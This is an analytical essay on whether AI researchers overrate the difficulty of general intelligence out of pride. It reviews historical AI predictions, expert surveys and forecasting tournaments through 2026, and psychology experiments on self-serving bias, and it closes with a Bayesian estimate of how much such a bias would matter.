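Few of the founders of AI research seem to have expected general intelligence to take seventy years. This counts against the self-regard argument, which implies that researchers would overestimate how long success will take.

### The early optimists

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for money to hold a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they proposed that ten men spend two months on subjects that included language, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves. They expected only "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems, although writers often describe the proposal as a plan to solve artificial intelligence in one summer.

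Their judgement about computers was further off. They accepted that existing machines might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of those machines. A large computer of the time performed tens of thousands of operations a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is tens of billions of times higher. If vanity contributed to this error, it made them overrate what clever programming could achieve.

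Predictions grew bolder in the 1960s. Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, claimed in 1965 that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky predicted in a 1967 book that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but he later disputed the quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

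The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was the best-known person to say that the problem was much harder than AI researchers expected. He argued in 1965 that the field would soon stall, and many AI researchers were furious with him. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous cases, including Dreyfus's criticism and the Dartmouth proposal, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

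Not everyone in the field was as hopeful as Simon. In the 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 AI researchers and computer scientists for their views, and AI Impacts describes them as "not especially optimistic". People remember the boldest statements, so the remembered ones are a poor guide to what most researchers thought.

A defender of the self-regard argument could also reply that Simon and Minsky hadn't failed yet, so only pride could have influenced their judgment in 1965. This is fair, but a defender who says so concedes that pride alone does not make researchers think the problem is hard. The reply also implies that forecasts should have become more pessimistic as the failures accumulated.

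### Ninety-five dates

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, paid two people to collect public predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for its arrival. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

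Armstrong and Sotala had expected predictions about the arrival of general intelligence to be poor, since the people who make them get no quick feedback. Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained, but someone who predicts general intelligence in twenty years may have retired before anyone can check.

AI Impacts later corrected the collection and analysed it again. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the six predictions made before 1980 probably gave systematically shorter waits than later ones. A defender of the self-regard argument would expect this pattern, but it could also arise if sensible people made longer forecasts after watching Simon's deadline pass.

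If failure gives researchers a personal motive to predict later dates, older researchers should do so more than younger ones, because they have usually had more failures to excuse. But the correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which means almost no relationship. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, likewise found that seniority did not predict people's dates. These results don't support the self-regard argument, though age is only a rough measure of failure, and young researchers may take on their teachers' disappointments.

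AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. People who think general intelligence is a century away rarely write articles saying so. A collection of public statements will therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### Why the known failures are nearly all too early

A more serious problem with counting failed predictions is that, until general intelligence arrives, only the predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Suppose that in 1965 ten people each predicted a different year for its arrival, one every ten years from 1975 to 2065, and that it will arrive in 2035. By 2026 six of the predictions have failed, all of them too early. The three that were too late won't be known to be wrong until 2035.

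Until general intelligence arrives, people can identify the optimists' mistakes but not the pessimists'. Keenable lists 23 people who made predictions about AI between 1950 and 2025, and reports that all but one predicted too early a date. But the list has this same limitation, because it includes only predictions whose deadlines had already passed.

Simon's twenty-year forecast was still wrong by a wide margin. But the list isn't enough to show that researchers have usually been too optimistic. That would require forecasts that people can already check for being either too optimistic or too pessimistic, or at least a record of how the same kind of researcher answered the same question over the years.

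### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has kept such a record since 2016 by surveying people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The main question is when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey, and the sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

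| Year of survey | Researchers | Year by which they gave it a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake.

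The expected wait fell by 27 years between the first survey and the last, though only eight years had passed. This is the best evidence so far for the self-regard argument. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If she expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. When a group moves its date earlier in three surveys running, its first date was probably too late, at least judging by its later forecasts.

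However, researchers took 12 of the 19 years off their forecast between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Even an unbiased forecaster can have one big surprise. Nobody can check either forecast yet, and if ChatGPT made researchers overexcited, the date they gave in 2016 may turn out to be more accurate.

The surveys may also have begun when researchers were unusually pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050, close to the answer researchers gave in 2024. The results are not directly comparable, because the earlier survey asked a different mix of people, including some at a conference on general intelligence, and only required a machine to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. But they don't suggest that researchers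 had long been too pessimistic and were steadily correcting it.

### The effect of a different question

AI Impacts asked some researchers about occupations instead of tasks. The question was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2024 the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer about tasks.

This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do everything a surgeon does can do the surgeon's job. The gap was even wider in earlier years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks in the 2023 survey, and the 2022 survey put occupations at 2164. Perhaps people who hear "task" think of something like writing a report, while people who hear "occupation" picture a nurse or a plumber at work.

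Predictions also depend on the form in which researchers are asked to answer. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others for the chance after a given number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that AI Impacts doesn't treat most of a 2019 survey by other researchers as comparable with its own, because they had reworded the definitions and answers are sensitive to such changes.

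Respondents also disagree with one another. In 2016 Asian researchers expected machines to do every task better than people in 30 years, while North American researchers expected this to take 74 years. To produce a single date, an analyst has to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski recommended showing the whole range of answers and combining the questions about tasks and occupations.

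The answers vary so much that it is hard to say that researchers as a group are biased by ten or twenty years. Someone could quote 2098 to argue that they exaggerate the difficulty, or 2042 to argue that they underestimate it. The change over time is more reliable than either date because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Both answers have moved earlier since 2022.

### Forecasts that people can already check

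In the 2016 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do this by about 2023. Forecasters have since repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI system would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI system did so in July 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension.

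The institute has since set up a standing panel and regularly asks it for new forecasts. In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

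This error is less serious than it sounds. The website changes its problems from time to time, and later sets could be harder. A commenter on the institute's post also points out that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had in effect predicted about two, so they were off by about three problems.

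A forecast from spring 2026 followed the same pattern. The panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

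### Tests are easier to predict than general intelligence

Even if experts keep underestimating test scores, general intelligence may not arrive sooner than they expect. Developers can train for a known test, as they could for ARC-AGI-3. An expert could also have predicted GPT-5.2's score exactly and still thought general intelligence was decades away, because most jobs lack the clear answers that programming problems have.

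Forecasts about less tidy tasks have often been too optimistic. Carlos Ghosn and Mark Fields, then the heads of Nissan and Ford and both on Keenable's list, promised driverless cars by about 2020. They had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but many engineers shared their view. Driverless cars took longer than predicted, while success at the Olympiad came sooner, which fits Narayanan's suggestion that machines do best where rules are fixed and feedback is quick. A forecaster who didn't allow for this could easily underestimate progress in mathematics while overestimating it in driving at the same time.

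The panel remains cautious in its forecasts for general intelligence. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

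The condition matters. Experts put a 25% chance on agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065, but only within the 80% of cases in which it happens this century. To reach a 50% chance overall, one needs

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

of those cases. If the chance grows evenly between 2050 and 2065, this gives a date of about 2057.

The standard is also high. The system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote instead describes the standard as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which version the panelists had in mind.) Most people are generally intelligent without outperforming 90% of lawyers, and a system could likewise be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense long before it met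 this standard.

### Optimists join the field

The people closest to AI research tend to expect the fastest progress. Portfolio reports that the institute's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that members of the public expected less than the experts in 71% of forecasts. When experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress. AI Impacts also found that, in MIRI's collection, people working on general intelligence were more optimistic than other AI researchers.

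The self-regard argument implies that AI researchers should be more pessimistic than outsiders, since they have the most failures to explain. One reason they are more optimistic is that optimists are more likely to go into the field. Suppose that 100 students think general intelligence is 20 years away and 900 think it is a century away. If half of the first group and 2% of the second go into AI, the field gets 50 optimists and 18 pessimists. Nearly three quarters of the researchers then expect success within 20 years, although 90% of the students thought it would take a century.

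Vanity could still affect forecasts in such a field. Each of those 68 people might have added ten years to their forecast because of it, and the group would still look optimistic compared with everyone else. Forecasts show only the combined effect of everything that influences researchers, so the optimism of those who join the field can hide a bias in the other direction.

Insiders may also know more. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2050 was about 20%, while the median among the few domain experts was 46%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that these forecasts came before ChatGPT led many people to expect AGI sooner.

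The choice of sample can also make a field look gloomier. AI Impacts thought that its latest survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where the group looks for names. Only about 10% of those invited replied. A reader of an AI Impacts post had already objected to the 2023 survey's 15% response rate, because people who answer may differ from people who don't.

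### Dates that move later

Recent revisions haven't all gone the same way. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. In July 2026 its users' median forecast was August 2028, later than the median in 2025, even though AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime.

This may not mean they had become more pessimistic. If an event has a one in five chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about three years, so every year without it pushes the median date back by a year. A date can also move because of a detail in the question. 80,000 Hours criticises Metaculus's stricter definition of general AI for including robotics, which is lagging, while leaving out long projects and new scientific insights. It adds that Metaculus's forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

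Others have moved their dates earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, so this is a different event from the one in Metaculus's question.

### A late date does not always mean a hard problem

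A forecast depends on both how hard the forecaster thinks the problem is and how much work and money she expects people to put into it. In 2016 few researchers foresaw that companies would soon spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computers for AI. A researcher who judged the difficulty correctly but underestimated the spending would have predicted too late a date.

In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Of those researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% said it requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

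The first three groups add up to 66%. Since 66% and 52.4% total more than 100%, at least 18% of the researchers must have both chosen one of the early answers and said that a breakthrough is necessary. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it shows that some researchers expect success soon and still think the problem takes deep insight, so early forecasts don't prove that researchers consider general intelligence easy.

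### Whether the errors have a constant direction

Predictions have erred in both directions. Simon and Minsky expected general intelligence far too early, and carmakers expected self-driving cars too early. Forecasters in the past decade mostly expected progress on examinations, programming and mathematics to come later than it did. Nobody will know whether the recent forecasts for general intelligence were too late until it arrives, or until people agree that it already has.

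The self-regard argument can accommodate the early errors if it applies only to predictions made after the first decades of failure. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, would explain why the founders were too hopeful, and self-regard would explain why their successors were too cautious. But ordinary learning from failure also explains the change. Researchers who had seen several waves of confident predictions fail had good reason to name later dates, and no good way of knowing that faster computers and a few ideas would suddenly make many tasks easier.

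The superforecasters' predictions are harder to reconcile with the argument. Most superforecasters had never tried to build an intelligent machine, so they had no failure to excuse, yet they underestimated progress at the Olympiad by more than the experts did. Injured pride probably doesn't explain why they were too cautious, and whatever does could have affected the researchers too.

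## Experiments on the biases that could distort the judgement

The self-regard argument depends on the claim that people who prize an ability and have failed to reproduce it will overrate how hard it is to reproduce. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, such as how people explain their failures and how they react to news about clever machines, but they have not tested it as a whole. They have also found biases that would make researchers think the problem is easier than it is.

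### Blaming the exam

*Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* illustrates the self-serving bias, people's tendency to take credit for success and blame something else for failure, with the example of a mathematics exam. Students who do well tend to credit their own ability, while those who do badly tend to say that the exam was unfairly difficult. Blaming the exam protects a student's opinion of himself, and according to the self-regard argument, AI researchers protect theirs in the same way by overestimating how hard general intelligence is.

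*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies of this bias and found that people are more likely to attribute good events than bad ones to lasting and wide-ranging qualities of their own. The average difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 83% of people's explanations of good events point to such qualities more strongly than their average explanation of a bad event does.

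But people can excuse a failure by blaming bad luck or saying that they didn't try, without exaggerating how hard the task was. Mullen and Riordan (1988), in *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings*, separated these explanations in a review of research on sport. The self-serving bias was moderate for ability, but small for effort, luck and the difficulty of the task. The self-regard argument depends on the bias about difficulty, which seems to be one of the weaker ones, at least among athletes, for whom a difficult task usually means a strong opponent.

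Mullen and Riordan also found that the bias tended to be greater in larger teams, and when people were explaining the team's result rather than their own. A research field is a little like a very large team, so its members might find it easier to excuse seventy years of collective failure than one bad project, though nobody seems to have checked this.

The bias also varies between cultures. Mezulis and her co-authors put it at 1.05 standard deviations in American samples and only 0.30 in Asian ones. A McGraw-Hill psychology textbook site describes a 1995 study of university students by Ng and colleagues. European New Zealanders ranked an exam's difficulty as the second most important reason for their failures, after their own effort. Chinese students in Singapore barely mentioned difficulty.

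If this bias affects forecasts, Asian researchers should expect general intelligence sooner than North American researchers do. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, they expected it 44 years sooner. This fits the self-regard argument better than most of the forecasting record does, but it is only one comparison, and the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, they may have read different newspapers or worked on different kinds of AI.

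These studies also don't establish whether the excuses are false, since sometimes the exam was too difficult. To show that people exaggerate a task's difficulty, an experimenter needs to know how hard the task is, and nobody knows how hard it is to build general intelligence.

### What effort does to value

Researchers might also overrate a problem because they have put a lot of work into it. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) asked people to judge a poem, telling some that it had taken the poet four hours and others that it had taken eighteen. The second group thought it was better. Judging work by the effort behind it is sensible when quality is hard to assess, since people usually take more trouble over better work.

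People also value things more when they have built them themselves. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had some people assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders offered an average of 78 cents to keep it, and the others offered 48 cents. However, in a later experiment, builders who had to stop before the last steps offered much less than those who finished.

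The unfinished box is closer to an AI researcher's situation before about 2020, and it suggests that effort without success doesn't make people fonder of the result. More importantly, these experiments measured how much people valued something. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a problem may come to think it's the most important one, but she won't necessarily overestimate how many ideas the solution needs.

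### The AI effect

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Santoro and Monin noticed that people often sounded defensive about it and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. They wondered whether people who feel that machines threaten their uniqueness change their idea of what makes someone human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this.

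The researchers listed twenty human attributes. Ten were attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a small gap between humans and AI on the first ten and a large gap on the others.

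They then had about 800 people read an article, half about advances in AI and half about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rate how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, and found it in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. In one of them, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect.

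The psychologists had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but people did not. Those who had just read that machines were getting good at logic still considered logic as essential as before. Most of the attributes that matter most for general intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and language, were among those that AI shares. So the experiments show that people will change their view of what is essential to being human to keep some of it unique to them, but they don't show that people will redefine intelligence to exclude machines.

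The experiments also did not measure how hard participants thought any of these attributes would be to build. Someone can think love is essential to being human without having an opinion about how hard it would be to program.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT came out, and people may react differently to a machine they have used. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the newsletter writer pilyoung describes a later study in which people exposed to ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind was unique in what it could do and feel, which is closer to conceding that uniqueness than to defending it.

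The clearest sign of defensiveness comes from art. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports experiments in which people liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative, when it was labelled as AI-made. The difference was greater among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was the same, its quality cannot explain the difference. But people may also care how an artwork was made, just as a buyer may pay more for an original than for a perfect copy. Pride may therefore not fully explain even this result.

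### Inflated standards

Overrating what people do can also make the problem look harder. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term anthropofabulation for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) takes the idea from research on animals. Psychologists had sometimes compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and concluded that the chimpanzees were less capable.

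Buckner thought critics of AI made the same kind of mistake when they called neural networks data-hungry. They would count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in at least ten images a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes, all from slightly different angles. The brain also replays memories during sleep and combines them into scenes that never happened. Buckner concluded that a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples.

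This weakens an argument that machine learning is missing ideas. Brooks took people's ability to learn from a few examples as a sign of this. But a person who can copy an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once has had years of practice with other letters. If people also need tens of thousands of examples, a machine doesn't need such an extraordinary method to match them.

The correction isn't always large enough, though. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimated that its opponent Lee Sedol could have played at most 50,000 in his life. Each of Lee's games would have to count as two thousand to match AlphaGo's total. Lee may well have replayed some games in his head hundreds of times, but surely not all of them.

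Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, described two further ways of underrating machines. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. One of their examples is a grammar test with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which the verb "are" has to match "keys", much earlier in the sentence. Researchers had found that people did better than language models on the hardest sentences of this kind. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

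*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that critics may expect a model to be almost perfect at grammar before they credit it with any knowledge of grammar, while ignoring the mistakes people make.

The second way of underrating machines is to assume that a method doesn't count unless people use it too. Chollet was right that a machine's skill at chess doesn't show that it has the general ability a person would need to learn the game. Millière and Rathkopf would agree, but they point out that an unfamiliar method doesn't show that a machine lacks general ability either. A program that uses a strange procedure can still add, provided that the procedure, unlike a table of memorised sums, works for new numbers.

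Such mistakes would lead researchers to overestimate how much work remains, as they do according to the self-regard argument. But Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers make them while trying to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting machines with human abilities they don't have. Many of those researchers remember programs that seemed clever until somebody asked an unexpected question, and that experience can make them too strict even if they aren't vain.

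### People who say it has arrived

Some authors believe that general intelligence already exists in machines and that others deny it partly out of pride. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already general, despite their flaws. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that people now recognise as general-purpose. They gave four reasons why people were reluctant to agree: distrust of the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, worry about the economic consequences, and human exceptionalism, the belief that people have something no machine could have.

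Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They blamed the disagreement on vague definitions, fear of what such machines would do to people's lives, and commercial interests that distort the debate. Fear is a different motive from pride, although Turing put the two together in his "heads in the sand" objection.

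Human exceptionalism is the only one of these explanations that closely resembles the self-regard argument, and it can explain a mistake only if there is one. Someone who says that the models of 2026 are not generally intelligent because they can't learn a clerk's job over several months may be using a stricter definition, which requires no hidden motive. A suspicious reader could also attribute a motive to Agüera y Arcas, because he works for Google, which sells such models.

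### Why researchers might expect to succeed soon

Pride can also make people too hopeful. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples, totalling more than 950,000 participants, and found that people rated themselves above their average peer by 0.78 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for abilities than for personality traits. A researcher who thinks she is cleverer than the people who failed before her can easily conclude that their failure has little to do with her own chances.

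The planning fallacy, which could account for the founders' early optimism, has experimental support. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 56 days on average, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

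The students had missed deadlines before, but Buehler and his co-authors found that people tend to blame past delays on special circumstances, such as a broken computer, which they don't expect to happen again.

The self-serving bias can also lead to optimism. A researcher whose program has failed can protect her pride by saying that the problem is immensely deep, but she can protect it equally well by saying that the computer was too small, the grant ran out too soon or the previous professor had the wrong approach. These other excuses suggest that the next attempt will work. We therefore can't predict from the experiments on self-serving bias whether wounded pride will make a forecast more optimistic or more pessimistic, because that depends on which excuse the researcher chooses.

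The planning fallacy mainly concerns people's own projects. When Buehler and his colleagues asked people to predict how long somebody else would take, the optimism went away. The fallacy should therefore affect a researcher's estimate of when her own team will succeed more than her estimate of when anyone will.

Another bias is overestimating how well one understands something. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked students to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they had to write out, step by step, how some of these devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people mistake being familiar with something for being able to explain it.

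Everyone is familiar with thinking, so the illusion could have led the founders of AI to believe that they roughly knew how reasoning or language worked and only had to write it down. Their successors are less likely to make this mistake, because writing a program is an even stricter test of understanding than writing an explanation, and AI researchers have been failing that test for decades.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

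The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers underestimate the problem for reasons particular to AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) listed four fallacies. An anonymous forum post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, answered them one by one.

**Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** Companies described the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz program Watson as first steps towards general AI. Mitchell quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The reviewer replied that some narrow work carries over, as when the methods behind AlphaGo led fairly quickly to MuZero, a program that could learn several games. The reviewer also thought the language model GPT-3 was already somewhat general. Later events support the reviewer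 on language models, since later models became much more general with largely the same kind of training, but they support Mitchell on Deep Blue, which led to very little outside chess.

**Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** Moravec warned about this mistake. Mitchell's example is a 2016 remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. She objected that a second of thought can involve a great deal of unconscious work. The reviewer agreed but thought researchers had learned this lesson by 2021.

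**Wishful mnemonics.** The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call such a part G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned only to exploit regularities in that test. The reviewer thought better journalism would help more than new terms, and that researchers who mention "AlphaGo's goal" can easily say more precisely what they mean.

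**Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell doubted that a program could be intelligent without something like a body. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) explain that she meant human learning depends on acting in the world, so a machine is unlikely to get common sense just by processing data. They say she wasn't proposing an extra ingredient beyond the brain. The reviewer considered the argument about the body her weakest, and wrote that even if the body did some of the computing, this would raise the amount needed by a factor of 2, 10 or 100, which faster computers would soon supply.

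That reply addresses how much computation is needed, but Mitchell was mainly talking about how people learn. A commenter on the review put her case better, with the example of a child playing with blocks. The child can push a block in different ways and compare what happens, while someone who only watches videos of blocks has to guess which of many things made the tower fall. If this is right, a machine without a body might need far more data, or might never learn some things. The language models of 2026 have learned a surprising amount without hands, though they could also learn from descriptions by people who have them.

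Mitchell proposed her fallacies to explain a historical pattern in which optimism about AI alternated with disappointment. She didn't test them in experiments. They explain the pattern only if researchers have been too optimistic, and the forecasts of the past decade mostly weren't too optimistic.

### Money

People who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to believe it, even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident and promised them a bonus for a good guess at how much the judge had awarded. Students playing the injured man guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the defendant when they learned their side before reading the file. The gap was much smaller when they learned it afterwards.

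An AI company has much more at stake than a bonus. Mitchell cites Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year. A founder who has read all the evidence about AI while running a company that needs investors is like a student who knew his side before he read the file.

But the incentive doesn't always favour optimism. McDermott warned in 1984 that if expectations collapsed, everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects, and they largely did. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. A young researcher who wanted a job then had reason to say general intelligence was far off, whereas in 2026 she has reason to say it is imminent. Since researchers gain money and reputation from different opinions at different times, these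 incentives can't explain a belief that has lasted since the 1950s.

### Has anyone tested AI researchers?

The participants in most of these experiments were students, athletes or members of the public. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI researchers overrate the difficulty of general intelligence because of self-regard. AI Impacts and others have surveyed researchers' forecasts, but no survey has varied what the researchers had at stake.

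The closest evidence is a study of researchers' language. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that words attributing human traits to language models were common and becoming more common. They argue that even experts do this automatically. This suggests that McDermott's complaint still applies, and that many researchers are quicker to see a likeness between machines and people than to deny one. But researchers can write that a model "thinks" out of convenience, and their articles don't show how hard they believe the problem is.

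A psychologist could test whether wounded pride makes AI researchers overestimate the difficulty of problems they fail to solve. She could give several hundred researchers a programming puzzle that about 40% of their colleagues can solve in an hour. She would tell half of them that the puzzle measures talent and the other half that she is only checking whether the software works. Those who failed would then guess what share of their colleagues could solve it. They would all have the same evidence about the puzzle, but only the first group would have had their talent called into question. If the first group guessed 15% and the second 35%, wounded pride would be the likely reason.

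Even this experiment would leave a gap, because an hour spent on a puzzle is very different from a career. But it would show whether the bias exists in the relevant people and roughly how large it is, both of which anyone who uses the self-regard argument now has to guess.

### How much the bias would matter

Suppose that someone starts with no idea whether general intelligence is hard, in the sense of needing many new ideas, and gives it a 50% chance. She then hears researchers say that it is. If they would say so with a probability of 0.9 if it were hard and 0.3 if it were not, the probability that it is hard becomes

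(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%

Now suppose that she learns that researchers are biased, and that they would call it hard with a probability of 0.8 even if it were not. The calculation becomes

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53%

The researchers' opinion has gone from fairly good evidence to almost none, but her probability that general intelligence is hard in itself is still slightly above the 50% she started with. If the bias were complete, researchers would be equally likely to call the problem hard whether or not it was, and she would be back at exactly 50%. This kind of bias can never take her below 50%, so the self-regard argument can't show that general intelligence is easy.

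She should also allow for her uncertainty about whether researchers have the bias. If she thinks there is an even chance that they do, the probability that they would call an easy problem hard is halfway between 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55. The table shows the results.

| Probability that researchers would call the problem hard if it were not | Probability that it is hard, given that they say so |
|---|---|
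| 0.3 (little bias) | 75% |
| 0.55 (an even chance of strong bias) | 62% |
| 0.8 (strong bias) | 53% |
| 0.9 (complete bias) | 50% |

Suppose instead that researchers are mostly biased towards optimism and hate to admit that the problem is hard. They would admit it with a probability of only 0.6 if it were hard, and 0.1 if it were not. If they do admit it, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. The admission is strong evidence because it goes against their bias, like a car salesman's warning that a car is unreliable.

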